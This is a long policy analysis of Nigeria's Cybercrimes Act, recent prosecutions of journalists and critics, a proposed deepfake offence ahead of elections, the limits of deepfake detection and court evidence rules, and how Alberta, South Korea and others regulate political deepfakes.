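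The article's criticism of the Cybercrimes Act goes too far. It says the Act does not clearly distinguish between the two groups, but neither the Act's forgery offence nor section 24 applies to someone who honestly believes a fake. Criminal defamation is the greater risk to such people. The article also accidentally illustrates its own argument by repeating the false claim that Otse shared the recording. This was presumably an honest mistake, which few people would want to prosecute.

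The argument against excusing sharers is that a fake does almost no public harm, such as frightening people in the South-East, until people share it. Ratel TV's own post reached few people, so most of the audience must have come through others who copied the clip, many of whom could have checked Otse's page first. The presidency made a similar point when it warned against "digitally amplified disinformation". On this view, a law that excuses sharers leaves the main cause of the damage untouched and gives every forger an easy defence, since he can always say he found the clip somewhere else.

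Sharing probably causes most of the damage, but criminal law may not be a good way to reduce it. Thousands of people may pass on a clip, and the police can charge only a few of them. They will tend to choose the people who are easiest to find, who are ordinary users with traceable accounts rather than the anonymous page that made the fake. If Folorunsho is right, this is what happened to Dennis.

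People also share fakes for different reasons. The X user whose post Onanuga quoted was ridiculing the recording, and Onanuga shared the altered video with his followers to condemn it. If sharing a deepfake were an offence regardless of intent, the law would cover both of them and any journalist who embedded the clip in a fact-check.

The sensible test is therefore whether the person sharing a recording knows it is fake. Someone who knowingly presents a fake recording as real deceives people just as the forger does and deserves similar treatment. A person may also learn that a recording is fake after posting it. Users commenting on Ratel TV's post asked where the video had come from and accused the page of editing it, and the post was still up when Dubawa checked. If a prosecutor could prove that an account's owner had read such warnings, understood that the clip was fake and kept promoting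 it, the fact that he first shared it in good faith would no longer be much of an excuse.

Harder cases involve people who post whatever attracts viewers and don't care whether it is true. A law that covered them would catch some professional spreaders of disinformation and address the worry about easy defences. It would also leave prosecutors to decide how much checking an ordinary person must do before posting. Onanuga would have struggled to meet such a standard, since he accused a man of a crime without looking at the man's Instagram page.

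## Could a new offence be used against critics?

A new offence could be used against critics in the same way as section 24. Since lawmakers narrowed that section in February 2024, the police and the DSS have still used it against journalists, an activist nurse and a politician who is now running for president. A carefully written deepfake offence would not cover anything those people published, but it would do little to stop critics from being jailed under it, because most of these people went to jail long before a court decided whether section 24 covered their words.

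### The ECOWAS Court's rulings

On 25 March 2022 the ECOWAS Court of Justice, the regional court that also ruled against the Twitter suspension, ordered Nigeria to amend section 24. The Socio-Economic Rights and Accountability Project (SERAP), a Nigerian human rights group, had brought the case. According to Newsdiaryonline's *Court orders Nigeria to align cybercrime law with international obligations*, the judges found that the 2015 wording breached the free-expression guarantees in the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Nigeria had argued that the section targeted online criminals and complied with the country's constitution.

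SERAP lost the other half of its case, which concerned 12 prominent people it said the authorities had harassed, arrested or prosecuted between 2015 and 2018. The court held that listing them did not prove the claim and refused compensation. The ruling therefore condemned the law without finding that anyone had abused it. SERAP's *CTC of Judgment by ECOWAS Court Prohibiting Prosecution for ‘Cyberstalking’* concludes that the police can no longer lawfully charge anyone with cyberstalking, but Newsdiaryonline and The Record's *ECOWAS Court orders Nigeria to amend Cybercrime Law* both describe a much narrower order to amend the section.

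The ECOWAS Court of Justice's reasoning is easier to follow in an earlier judgment on the same section, *Laws and Rights Awareness Initiatives v. Federal Republic of Nigeria* (2020). The judges asked whether the restriction on speech was set out in a sufficiently clear law, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary and proportionate. The group that sued complained mainly about vague phrases such as "grossly offensive". The court accepted that people could read the phrase differently but decided that the section gave them adequate guidance. It also accepted protecting other people's rights as a legitimate aim. But it found the restriction disproportionate because the section punished offences against interests such as honour and reputation with heavy fines and up to ten years in prison. Nigeria had offered no argument on proportionality.

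Leadership reports that the 2022 judgment called section 24 "arbitrary, vague, and repressive". Newsdiaryonline's detailed account does not include that phrase, and "vague" would contradict what the court had decided two years earlier. The objection to the severity of the punishments is better documented.

### What the 2024 amendment fixed

In 2020 the court excused the law's vague wording about offensive, insulting or annoying messages but condemned its penalties. The amendment removed most of that wording and left the penalties unchanged, though they now apply to less speech.

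SERAP went back to the ECOWAS Court in January 2025 to challenge the new version of Section 24. Nairametrics' *SERAP asks ECOWAS Court to repeal Section 24 of Nigeria's Cybercrimes Act* (2025) reports that SERAP wanted an order to repeal or amend the section, and that the court had not yet set a hearing date. SERAP's complaint about vagueness is reasonable, because a prosecutor can stretch "breakdown of law and order" to fit almost any angry post about the government.

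### Five cases since the amendment

| Defendant | What they published | What the case is about | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omoyele Sowore | Posts calling President Tinubu a "criminal" | Insult, charged as falsehood | On trial, with a ruling due on 14 December 2026 |
| Friday James Alefia | Reports accusing a lawmaker of extortion and electoral fraud | Alleged falsehood | In prison on 1 December 2025, unable to meet his bail terms |
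| Stanley Ugagbe | A report accusing a central bank executive of corruption | Alleged falsehood, harassment and defamation | In prison in July 2026, with a bail hearing set for 21 September |
| Paul Jibrin Oweleke | Broadcasts that allegedly called for a coup | Incitement | In custody until a bail hearing on 16 June 2026 |
| Olamide Thomas | A protest video condemning Tinubu and the police chief | Insult | Granted bail in January 2025 |

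Sowore, who publishes the news site Sahara Reporters, wrote the posts in August 2025. He also accused Tinubu of lying about the level of corruption in the country, according to allAfrica's *Sowore Seeks Adjournment, Trial Resumes November 3* (2026). The DSS told him, X and Facebook's owner Meta to delete the posts. About a week later it charged all three, according to allAfrica's *Nigerian Govt Charges Sowore, Facebook, X With Cybercrimes Over Anti-Tinubu Posts* (2025).

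Media Rights Agenda's *DSS Arraigns Sowore for Alleged Cyberbullying* describes the DSS's theory that Sowore made a false claim by calling the president a criminal. Even after the amendment, a prosecutor can still bring a case over an insult by treating it as a false statement of fact. Some voters would take "criminal" literally, but many would hear it as ordinary political abuse.

The judge, Mohammed Umar, first released Sowore on bail without requiring any money. The Guardian Nigeria's *Sowore arraigned over alleged cybercrime* reports that one condition barred him from making statements capable of inciting the public or undermining national security, a serious restriction for a politician. Umar revoked that bail in June 2026 and sent him to Kuje prison, near Abuja, on 22 June. Eight days later the court granted bail again, at 200 million naira (about $145,000). *Court grants Sowore N200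 million bail in alleged cybercrime trial* (Ede, 2026) reports that one surety had to be a traditional ruler from Sowore's community and the other had to own land in Abuja.

If the DSS is right, Sowore caused much of the delay since then. The agency told the court that he had obtained at least 14 adjournments when the law allows five, according to allAfrica's *DSS Asks Court to Foreclose Sowore's Defence for Exceeding Adjournment Ceiling* (2026). It wants the judge to close the defence case. On 7 December Umar also refused to make INEC's chairman produce election forms that Tinubu had filed in 1999 and before the 2023 vote, according to THISDAY's *Sowore Suffers Another Loss in DSS Cyberbullying Trial as Court Rejects Subpoena* (2026). Sowore presumably hoped the forms would support what he had said about the president. Umar called the request frivolous and in bad faith, partly because the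 chairman had not written the forms. If Umar closes the defence on 14 December, the lawyers could be preparing their final arguments in the last weeks of a presidential campaign in which Sowore is a candidate.

Alefia runs the site Naija News Today. Police arrested him at his home in Lagos State on 23 September 2025, took his phone and laptop, and moved him to Abuja. They charged him 15 days later, and he entered his plea on 12 November. A court then set bail at 20 million naira (about $14,000) with two sureties, which he could not meet. According to CPJ's *Friday James Alefia*, the charge sheet listed the headlines of four of his reports.

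Security officers pulled Ugagbe, a reporter for the site Secret Reporters, out of a taxi in Abuja on 1 July 2026. The police freed him without charge after five days. He went back for his phone and laptop on 13 July. The next day, a court remanded him for two months because the prosecutor wanted time to answer his bail application and the courts were about to close for their annual recess. CPJ's *Nigeria jails journalist for 2 months pending trial over corruption reporting* (2026) lists six charges against him and his publisher, Fejiro Oliver, who was abroad.

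One of those charges is under section 24(2)(c), the online extortion offence. CPJ says the charge is for harming the executive's reputation and mentions no demand for money or anything else. The charge sheet may allege such a demand, but if it doesn't, the police have used an extortion offence against a published news report.

Something similar happened to another reporter, Sodeeq Atanda, in September 2025. He had accused a university vice-chancellor of sexual misconduct, and the vice-chancellor petitioned the police, alleging "blackmail" among other things. Officers held Atanda for 11 hours and pressed him to name his sources, according to Global Voices' *How censorship is limiting digital development in Nigeria*. The coalition did not define "blackmail", and these two cases suggest how an official under investigation might use the word.

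The case against Oweleke is different, because any government may punish a serious call for a coup. The DSS alleges that in May 2025 he used his channel, Oweleke TV, to urge the army to overthrow Tinubu as soldiers had done in Burkina Faso. But the agency charged him under the false-message offence, and the charges that TheNigeriaLawyer describes do not identify a false statement. A call for soldiers to seize power is neither true nor false. A second count alleges that he put the president "and the office of the President" in fear of death or violence, although only a person can be put in fear. Nigeria's Criminal Code has offences for treason and for inciting mutiny, which would fit the allegation better.

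Thomas made her Facebook Live video in October 2024, at a memorial for the victims of a crackdown on protests against police brutality. She told Global Voices that police then lured her uncle with a fake business offer and used him to find her. They demanded an apology and took her to court on 20 December. She spent about three weeks in custody before a court granted her bail.

### How many prosecutions?

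CPJ has the most reliable count, though it covers only journalists. It found that at least 25 were prosecuted under the Cybercrimes Act before the amendment and that Alefia was the sixth since. Including Ugagbe brings the total since the amendment to at least seven. Global Voices attributes different figures to CPJ, at least 29 since 2015 and nine since the amendment, which cannot be reconciled with CPJ's own page.

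CPJ's figures work out to just under three prosecutions of journalists a year before the amendment and a little over three a year between then and December 2025. The numbers are too small to show an increase, and some cases never become public, but there is no sign in them that the new wording reduced prosecutions. Nobody seems to have published a count that includes ordinary citizens such as Thomas, or a count of how many of these cases ended in conviction.

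### The constitutional test

Section 39 of Nigeria's constitution protects freedom to hold opinions and to receive and share ideas and information. Section 45 lets the National Assembly limit that freedom by a law that is "reasonably justifiable in a democratic society". Such a law must serve defence, public safety, public order, public morality or public health, or protect other people's rights.

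The African Charter adds a similar test, which Nigerian judges can also apply because Nigeria made the Charter part of its domestic law in 1983. Article 9 protects the right to express opinions "within the law". In the 2020 case, the ECOWAS Court followed other international courts and required the law to be clear, to have a legitimate aim and to be proportionate. Nigeria had argued that any law passed by an elected parliament and signed by the president was enough, which would have meant that the Charter protected only what parliament had not yet banned.

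The court also relied on principles adopted in 2019 by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which oversees the Charter. The principles are guidance rather than treaty law, but they directly address the coalition's subject. Under them, public figures must tolerate more criticism than other people, and nobody should be liable for a true statement, an opinion or a statement that was reasonable in the circumstances. States should repeal laws against sedition, insult and false news, and should not jail people for defamation. A government may restrict speech on national security grounds only if there is a real risk of harm closely linked to that speech.

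The principles prefer civil claims to prosecution, provided the damages are proportionate. But civil claims can also intimidate critics. *Court Judgment Raises Concerns About Civic Freedoms in Nigeria* reports that in May 2026 a Nigerian high court ordered SERAP to pay 100 million naira to two DSS officials, after SERAP accused DSS officers of unlawfully invading its office. The award was 14 times the maximum fine for sending a false message under section 24.

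### An offence that protects leaders

The coalition's demand covers deepfakes of anyone but emphasises leaders. Lawmakers could follow that emphasis and, for example, set a ten-year sentence for publishing a malicious deepfake of the president, a minister or INEC's chairman.

The aim would be legitimate, since officials have reputations and a fake announcement can cause disorder. Clarity would depend on how the law defined "malicious". The offence would probably fail on proportionality, because it would give the most protection to people who need it least and whom the principles expect to be the most tolerant. A president has a spokesman and can be on every television channel within the hour, while a teacher whose face appears in a fabricated nude video has no such means of reply. The law would also do nothing for opposition politicians such as Atiku Abubakar and Peter Obi, so its supporters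 could hardly defend it as a way to keep the election fair.

Supporters could reply that a fake of the president declaring an emergency is far more dangerous than a fake of a teacher. But lawmakers could define the offence in terms of panic and violence without mentioning anyone's job, and it would then also cover a fake of a cleric or a herders' leader.

### The case for a narrow offence

Supporters of a new law can fairly argue that section 24 is a poor guide to how it would be used. A new offence could require that someone used AI to fabricate a recording of a real person, knew it was fabricated, presented it as genuine and intended to cause serious harm. It could exempt satire, journalism and fact-checking. None of the five defendants in the table would be guilty of that offence. Sowore and Thomas spoke as themselves, and the case against Oweleke concerns his own broadcasts. Alefia and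 Ugagbe face charges over news reports, with no allegation that they faked a recording.

Such an offence would also restrict very little valuable speech. Cloning Obi's voice to make him seem to threaten Muslims doesn't criticise him or express an opinion about him. It makes him appear to speak against his will, which interferes with his freedom of expression and with voters' right to know what he thinks. The fake recordings of Tinubu and Obi show that officials and candidates are real victims, and they don't lose their rights by entering politics. The principle against punishing false news is an obstacle, but a court could reasonably distinguish a false story from a counterfeit of a particular person.

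Lawmakers would have to define harm carefully in the fourth element. Almost all political speech is meant to harm somebody's chances, and a satirist may want the governor to lose as much as a forger does. If "harm" included embarrassment or lost votes, a prosecutor could prove intent against nearly anyone who opposed the person in the video, and the verdict would then depend on whether the judge thought the video was obviously a joke. Limiting harm to extortion, violence, sexual humiliation and deception about how or when to vote would exclude some damaging fakes, but verdicts would depend much less on whether the judge recognised a joke.

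### Would the limits restrain arrests?

Requiring proof of knowledge and a particular purpose would probably not protect critics much. The amended false-message offence already requires both, but a prosecutor has to prove them only at trial, long after the police can make an arrest. By the beginning of December 2025, Alefia had spent ten weeks in custody, and nobody had yet proved that any of his reporting was false.

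Ibrahim Moshood, a lawyer who spoke to Global Voices, thinks the amended text is clear enough and that the police ignore it when it suits them. He thinks the detention is the real punishment, because prosecutors delay bail until the person is frightened and then drop the case. That matches Thomas's account and some of what happened to Ugagbe, but not Sowore's trial, in which the DSS is pushing for a verdict and Sowore keeps asking for more time.

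A deepfake offence would require fabrication, which protects people who criticise politicians in their own words. It would give much less protection to someone who publishes a genuine secret recording, because the politician in it can tell the police that it is fake. If the law had existed in 2023, a complaint from Obi's camp about his leaked call with a bishop could have been enough for police to arrest the editors of Peoples Gazette and seize phones containing their source's name. People are also likely to be accused by mistake, as when the president's spokesman called for Martins Otse's prosecution over a video that somebody else had altered.

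The police could already arrest those editors under section 24, so a new offence would add danger mostly through its penalties and the powers attached to it. An offence with a short maximum sentence would slightly increase the risk that journalists face now. Classing the same conduct as terrorism would increase it much more, because a court could then order 60 days' detention at a time. The risk would also depend on which agency enforced the offence. The DSS answers to the president and is prosecuting Sowore and Oweleke for what they said about him.

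Rules about procedure would therefore protect critics better than a longer list of exemptions. The law could require a summons instead of an arrest unless somebody was in danger, a senior prosecutor's consent before any charge, and a judge's warrant before officers searched a journalist's phone. These rules would help only if the police obeyed them. Nigerian law already forbids arresting one person in place of another, yet Thomas says officers looking for a friend of hers held his elderly mother for hours. When prosecutors held up Alefia's bail hearing, the court fined them 50,000 naira, or about $34. An agency that had to pay a wrongly detained journalist several million naira would have a better reason to check the recording before detaining anyone.

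## Can the police and the electoral commission prove that a recording is fake?

The police and INEC can sometimes prove that a recording is fake, especially if somebody finds the genuine footage that the forger altered. Neither has published evidence that its software works reliably on the compressed clips Nigerians share, and no public test supports the police's reported figure of 99 per cent accuracy. A criminal court would also need to know who made the file, which detection software can't establish.

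### Four ways to check a recording

Investigators can look for traces left by the software. Voice-cloning programs typically predict roughly how loud each frequency is at each moment, and another component converts this into audible sound. The conversion can leave faint, regular patterns that most listeners wouldn't notice. In a face swap, an analyst might find a seam where the new face meets the neck, or lips that stay open on a "b" or a "p". Each new generation of software removes some of these faults, so their absence is only weak evidence that a recording is real.

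Most detection programs are trained classifiers. Their developers collect thousands of recordings known to be real or fake, and adjust a neural network until it separates the two. The program then gives each new recording a score, and somebody has to decide how high the score must be for the recording to count as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine recordings. A classifier can pick up patterns that no human would, but some of them may be accidents of the training data. If none of the fakes in that data had background noise, the program may flag anyone who speaks in a quiet room.

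An investigator can also compare the clip with genuine recordings. Comparing voices helps expose a human impressionist but is much less useful against a clone, because cloning software is designed to reproduce the features being compared. Movement may be harder to copy. In *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* (2019), Agarwal, Farid and colleagues modelled how individual American politicians moved their heads and faces while speaking, and used the models to identify impostors. Somebody could build similar models of Tinubu, Atiku and Obi from public footage, but not of a person with only two videos online.

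The most convincing comparison is between the recording and the material the forger used to make it. TheCable exposed the 2023 vote-rigging audio largely by showing that its phrases came from old speeches.

Provenance data is more useful for showing that a recording is genuine than that it is fake. Under C2PA, a technical standard backed by camera makers and software companies, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record of how it made the file. The record includes a digital fingerprint of the contents, so later changes can be detected. Some AI companies attach similar records to their generators' output, or hide a watermark in the pixels or sound. But a forger can remove the record or use a generator that adds none, and most genuine phone recordings don't have one either, so a missing record is not evidence that a recording is fake.

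### What WhatsApp does to a clip

WhatsApp shrinks most pictures and videos before sending them, and it records voice notes at a low data rate. This compression discards detail that people barely notice, including many of the traces that AI generators leave. It also adds faults, such as blocky patches around a face, that an analyst could mistake for signs of forgery.

Classifiers can fail for the same reasons. They may miss a fake because its traces have gone, or flag a genuine clip because it differs from the clean recordings in the training data. Developers can reduce these errors by training on compressed copies.

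Comparing a recording with source footage is the check least affected by compression. Anyone can recognise a sentence from an old speech after five rounds of compression, although fine measurements of the voice become less reliable. Attached provenance records are the least likely to survive, because WhatsApp normally removes them when it processes a file. A watermark in the pixels or sound may survive mild compression but is less likely to survive someone filming the screen.

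Forwarding a clip on WhatsApp doesn't necessarily compress it again, since the app can pass on the file it has already processed. Most of the damage happens when people save a clip, post it on TikTok, record it from the screen and send the result back to a WhatsApp group. A viral clip has often gone through this several times, so the recordings that matter most tend to be in the worst condition for testing. The first person to receive one can help by keeping the phone and sending the file to the police as a document, which WhatsApp doesn't compress further.

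### Scores outside the laboratory

Detectors that do very well in the laboratory can do badly on fakes from real life. Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* with 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated on social media or that people had submitted to a detection service in 2024. The material came from 88 websites and was in 52 languages.

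The researchers measured performance partly by a score called AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine recording. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Compared with older benchmarks, the AUC of leading open-source detectors fell by 50 per cent for video, 48 per cent for audio and 45 per cent for images, so a detector that had been almost perfect was now close to guessing. Commercial programs did better, with the best a little under 90 per cent accurate on audio and a little under 80 per cent on video, but they still fell short of the researchers' estimate of about 90 per cent for human forensic analysts.

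Those fakes are now two years old, and both generators and detectors have changed since, so the gap could be smaller or larger today. But developers can only train a detector on fakes that already exist, so some gap is likely whenever a new generator appears.

Nobody seems to have published a 2025 or 2026 test of deepfake detectors on Nigerian-accented English or on Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo speech. Results from tests elsewhere may not apply to them. Leadership lists narrow training data among the main obstacles to detection, and ASVspoof, a widely used series of test sets for fake speech, consists of English recordings. Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo are tonal languages, in which a change of pitch can change the meaning of a word. A detector trained on English pitch patterns could plausibly misjudge them, but without a test nobody knows how often this would happen, or whether the detector would miss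 more fakes or flag more genuine recordings as fake.

People can also notice things that software misses. TechCabal's *Road to 2027* (2025) describes a 2024 deepfake in which Tinubu seemed to announce plans to buy Chelsea football club because its defeats gave him a "heart attack". A program that examined only the pixels and sound could not detect the absurdity that would make a Nigerian viewer suspicious at once.

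### The police claim of 99 per cent

Ncube (2026) reported in *Nigeria Police Target AI Fakes Before Vote* on 12 November 2026 that the Nigerian police claim to spot deepfakes with 99 per cent accuracy. Searches found no original police statement containing the figure and no test supporting it. There is no public record of which program the police use, who tested it, or which recordings and languages they tested it on.

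The police may be quoting the number in good faith. Many detectors reach 99 per cent on laboratory data, so the figure may come from a supplier. Officers are getting some training in AI, but UNDP's *Shaping the Future of Policing* describes the force's first course as covering surveillance analytics, predictive policing and ethics, which are different skills from audio forensics.

Even if the figure is right, its usefulness depends on how many of the clips checked are fake. Suppose the police scan 10,000 clips from social media, of which 200 are fake, with a tool that correctly identifies 99 per cent of both fake and genuine clips. The tool flags 198 of the fakes, but it also flags 98 of the 9,800 genuine clips, so about a third of its 296 flags are wrong.

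If only 10 of the 10,000 clips are fake, the tool flags all or nearly all of the fakes, along with about 100 genuine clips. Roughly nine in ten flags are then wrong, even though the tool's error rates are the same as before.

| Fakes among 10,000 clips | Accuracy on both kinds | Fakes flagged | Genuine clips flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 99% | 198 | 98 | 33% |
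| 10 | 99% | About 10 | About 100 | 91% |
| 200 | 90% | 180 | 980 | 84% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 4,950 | 50 | 1% |

The accuracy in the 90 per cent row is slightly higher than the best commercial result on real audio in 2024. The last row is closer to ordinary police work, where officers test a clip because somebody has complained about it and there is already a good chance that it is fake. A tool with 99 per cent accuracy would be valuable there, but it would be a poor basis for arresting people whose posts a computer had picked out of millions.

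The police also need to explain what they mean by "accuracy". A program that called every clip genuine would catch no fakes, but it would be 98 per cent accurate on a batch of 10,000 clips with 200 fakes, and 99.9 per cent accurate if only 10 were fake. To show how well their tools work, the police would have to publish the share of fakes the tools catch and the share of genuine clips they wrongly flag, preferably for Nigerian speech that has passed through WhatsApp.

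Running a second tool could help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to the first tool's. If it were also 99 per cent accurate, both tools would flag 196 of the 200 fakes and only about one genuine clip. But developers often train detectors on the same data, so two of them may well be wrong about the same recording.

If the police wrongly flag a genuine recording as fake, they could arrest someone by mistake. A politician caught on the recording could also cite the police result as official support for calling it fake.

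### INEC's Artificial Intelligence Division

INEC approved its Artificial Intelligence Division in May 2025, as the News Agency of Nigeria reported at the time in Oloniruha's *INEC creates AI division to harness elections*. By April 2026, African Liberty's commentary *Safeguarding Nigeria’s Elections in the AI Era* was urging INEC to equip the division to deal with AI-generated content. Oyeyemi (2026), in *2027*, published on 6 October, and Suleiman (2026), in *INEC Sets Up AI Unit to Combat Election Misinformation Ahead of 2027 Polls*, published on 25 November, still presented the division as new.

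Detecting deepfakes was never its main purpose. When INEC announced it, commissioner Sam Olumekun mentioned fake news and manipulated content, but also better use of data, voter services and the distribution of election materials.

International IDEA, an intergovernmental democracy organisation, gives the fullest description of the INEC division in a case study, Arizona State University's *Country Profile*. The study relies mainly on interviews with election officials and on their internal documents, so it is largely INEC's own account. The division is part of the Information and Communication Technology (ICT) Department and advises the rest of the commission. It can propose AI projects, but a committee must review the ICT Department's proposals and the full commission must approve them. The study gives no staff numbers, and it describes no power to investigate suspects, demand data from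 platforms or order them to remove a clip.

INEC's working AI tools check its own records and would not help to decide whether a recording of a candidate was real. One compares faces on the voter register to find people who have registered more than once. After the 2021–2022 registration exercise, it processed about 12.3 million new registrations and identified more than 2.78 million invalid entries for review. Another compares the result sheet from a polling station with the figures officials submitted. Innocent (2026), in *2027*, reported in September that INEC had started using AI to find discrepancies and fake results.

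The closest tool for proving that a recording is fake is the INEC Disinformation Detection Platform, which was still in development in early 2026. INEC wants it to scan social media and news sites in real time, alert staff and pass suspicious material to fact-checkers. The published feature list covers finding and tracking content, but not how the platform would establish that a voice was cloned. There is no public sign that INEC has started using it.

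Amupitan, the commission's chairman, acknowledged that AI had made manipulated video, audio and images increasingly hard to detect, according to Premium Times' *AI-driven disinformation major threat to 2027 general election* (2026). On 25 November his press secretary told a conference on his behalf that INEC was strengthening its capacity to detect deepfakes and synthetic voices, but Suleiman's report of the speech doesn't name any detection tools.

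Deepfakes may have been a low priority for INEC's technical staff. *AI for Electoral Integrity & E-Governance* (Bayode, 2025), a slide presentation by the commission's ICT director, lists uses of AI from voter registration to result management but doesn't mention deepfakes. The slides are dated April 2025, before the division existed, but the conference website lists them under April 2026, which would make the omission more worrying.

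INEC's policy on its own use of AI, in force since September 2025, covers accrediting voters, monitoring elections and collating results, according to EconoTimes' *Nigeria’s INEC Sets Human Checks for Election AI Ahead of 2027 Vote* (2026). The policy sensibly requires testing and human verification, and the commission must approve a pilot report before using a system nationwide. If INEC applied the same standard to a deepfake detector, it would have little time to finish a pilot before 16 January.

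Outside groups might supply a tool sooner. In October the civil society organisation Yiaga Africa awarded 13 million naira to the team behind Election GPT, a proposed system for checking election observers' reports. EconoTimes says the system would also flag suspicious media for human review, but that feature depends on a planned link to the detection service TrueMedia. The award announcement did not say that INEC had adopted the system.

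INEC has a more immediate problem with its own preliminary voters' register, which reportedly contains pictures that look AI-generated. The Deutsche Welle report on allAfrica mentions exaggerated facial features, duplicate names and dead people. Only the faces suggest AI, since voters' registers included dead people long before AI existed. Amupitan says INEC is investigating. Checking these pictures should be easier than checking a viral video, because INEC has the files as officials uploaded them and can ask the voters to appear in person.

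INEC can counter one dangerous kind of fake without a detector. If a video shows one of its officials announcing an invented result, the commission can compare the figures with its own and publish the correct ones within minutes.

### Getting a recording into evidence

The Evidence Act 2011, which the National Assembly amended in 2023, governs how Nigerian courts treat electronic records. Under Section 84, the main rule, a party relying on a computer-produced document must show that the computer was regularly used for the activity in question, that people regularly gave it that kind of information, that it was working properly, and that the document came from that information. A certificate signed by someone responsible for the computer can prove these points.

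The courts enforce the requirement. In *Kubor v Dickson* (2012), a dispute over the governorship of Bayelsa State, the Supreme Court rejected internet printouts because the party relying on them had not met the conditions.

Section 84 suits a bank's records much better than a clip from an anonymous Facebook account. If a forger posted a fake confession by a governor, the officer who downloaded it would probably sign a certificate about the computer that made the copy. The certificate would show only that the copy matched what was on Facebook, not whether the governor had spoken the words. A court could therefore admit a deepfake as evidence if the paperwork was in order, and somebody would still have to prove that it was fake.

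The police and the electoral commission would usually need an expert to prove that a recording is fake. Section 68 of the Evidence Act lets people who are "specially skilled" in a science give their opinion, and the judge decides how much weight it deserves. The section doesn't require the expert's method to have a known error rate, but a good defence lawyer would ask for one, and ask whether anyone had tested the detection program on compressed Igbo speech.

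A prosecutor who only had a detector's score could also accidentally mislead the court by claiming that a recording flagged by a tool with 99 per cent accuracy has only a 1 per cent chance of being genuine. The chance can be higher, as the table above shows, because it also depends on how likely the recording was to be fake before anyone tested it. The other evidence in the case has to establish that likelihood.

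The other evidence may well be enough. The governor can testify that he never said the words, and his staff can show that he was in another city on the day of the supposed conversation. An investigator may find the speech that the forger took the pictures from. Together with an expert's analysis, this could prove the forgery beyond reasonable doubt, the standard for any crime. The case then wouldn't depend on a program that nobody in the courtroom could explain.

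### Proving who made the file

A platform's records can connect an upload to an account, an internet address and perhaps a phone number. The Cybercrimes Act requires service providers to keep traffic data and subscriber information for two years, and Nigerians must link their SIM cards to a national identity number. But a SIM's registered owner may have sold or lent it, and an internet address may belong to a café. Most of the platforms are foreign companies. Nigeria joined the Budapest Convention in 2022, which gives it a formal way to request data from other member countries, though an answer can take months.

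These records identify who posted a file, but that person may not have made it. The dispute over the fake Tinubu audio is about whether the person who posted it also made it. A perfect deepfake detector would not settle that, because Ifechukwu Dennis's accusers and defenders both accept that the voice is fake.

To prove who made a fake recording, investigators need evidence of how it was made. A suspect's computer might contain voice samples, the typed script, rejected versions and an editing project saved before the clip first appeared online. If the forger used a commercial cloning service, the company may have his account details, payment records and the text he entered, but there may be no company records if he ran free software on his own laptop.

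Officers also have to preserve what they find. They should copy the whole drive, calculate a digital fingerprint of the copy and record everyone who handles it, so that the defence can check that nothing changed. If they scroll through a phone before copying it, they may alter dates that would have shown whether the suspect created the file or downloaded it.

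## How do other countries punish political deepfakes?

Alberta, South Korea, California, the European Union and Kenya have tried very different rules, but none treats a political deepfake as terrorism. Only South Korea and Kenya threatened offenders with prison, and a Kenyan court has since struck down both of Kenya's offences. Nobody seems to have published an evaluation showing that any of these rules made an election fairer. They are therefore more useful to Nigerian drafters as examples of wording and of what can go wrong than as proof that such laws work.

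### Alberta: fines and a list of protected people

The Canadian province of Alberta has had a year-round ban on deepfakes of certain political figures since 16 April 2026. Elections Alberta's *Election Finances and Contributions Disclosure Act Summary of Changes* (2026) lists the people covered as party leaders, ministers, members of the legislature, candidates, people seeking a nomination or a party leadership, and election officials. The ban comes close to what the coalition seemed to want, except that it protects the opposition on the same terms as the government.

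The Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *Justice Statutes Amendment Act, 2026* (2026) defines a deepfake as a depiction so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it, made mainly with technology rather than by a human impersonator. The definition doesn't mention AI, so it would cover a recording spliced with ordinary software, like the 2023 vote-rigging audio of Atiku Abubakar.

The act is stricter with people who make deepfakes than with people who share them. It bans creating a deepfake that would be likely to mislead voters if its creator published it, whatever the creator intended and even if they never publish it. Sharing a deepfake is illegal only if the sharer intends to mislead voters. Someone who forwards a fake confession believing it is real would not break the law, but election officials could still have the clip taken down because its maker did.

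Elections Alberta's *Amendments to Provincial Electoral Legislation Now in Force* (2026) states that "There is no exception for satire." The only exemption is for deepfakes whose subject consented. A clip clearly labelled as parody is unlikely to mislead anybody, so its maker is at less risk than a deadpan satirist who wants to fool the audience for a few seconds.

A person who breaks the rule faces a penalty of up to 10,000 Canadian dollars, and an organisation up to 100,000. The Election Commissioner can also order someone to stop distributing a deepfake and destroy it, without going to court first. Ignoring the order is an offence, with fines of up to the same amounts for each day it continues. One flaw is that the commissioner is on the list of people the rule protects, so he could order the destruction of a video about himself. A Nigerian version of the rule might let INEC's chairman,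 whom the coalition named as a potential victim, do the same.

Elections Alberta was still developing its procedures at the end of April, and there is no public sign yet of a penalty or an evaluation.

Canada's federal parliament has also passed a ban. BetaKit's *Canada bans “sophisticated deepfakes” of political figures* reports that the ban requires intent to mislead for both making and sharing a deepfake, and allows a defence of parody or satire. This wording is better because it spares people who did not mean to mislead anyone.

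### South Korea: a ban for 90 days

In December 2023 South Korea's National Assembly banned making, editing or posting realistic AI-generated campaign material in the 90 days before an election. Open Net Korea's *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025) gives the penalty as up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won (roughly $6,800 to $34,000). Outside the 90 days, campaigners can use such material if they label it.

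While in force, the ban applies even if the content is true or labelled, or the person shown agreed to it. Lawmakers first favoured requiring labels. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026), they changed their minds after a committee member argued that fake videos were hard to define in law and easy to abuse.

A blanket ban avoids having to define "malicious", the word on which the coalition's proposal depends. But it covers harmless material, such as a picture that spread in May 2026 of a man carrying his shopping through a market who resembled a candidate. Election officials say people often ask why they are interfering with fans' posts. Open Net Korea, a digital rights group, asked the Constitutional Court in October 2025 to strike down the ban, arguing that the offence of publishing false facts already covered harmful deepfakes. The ban still applied to the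 local elections of 3 June 2026.

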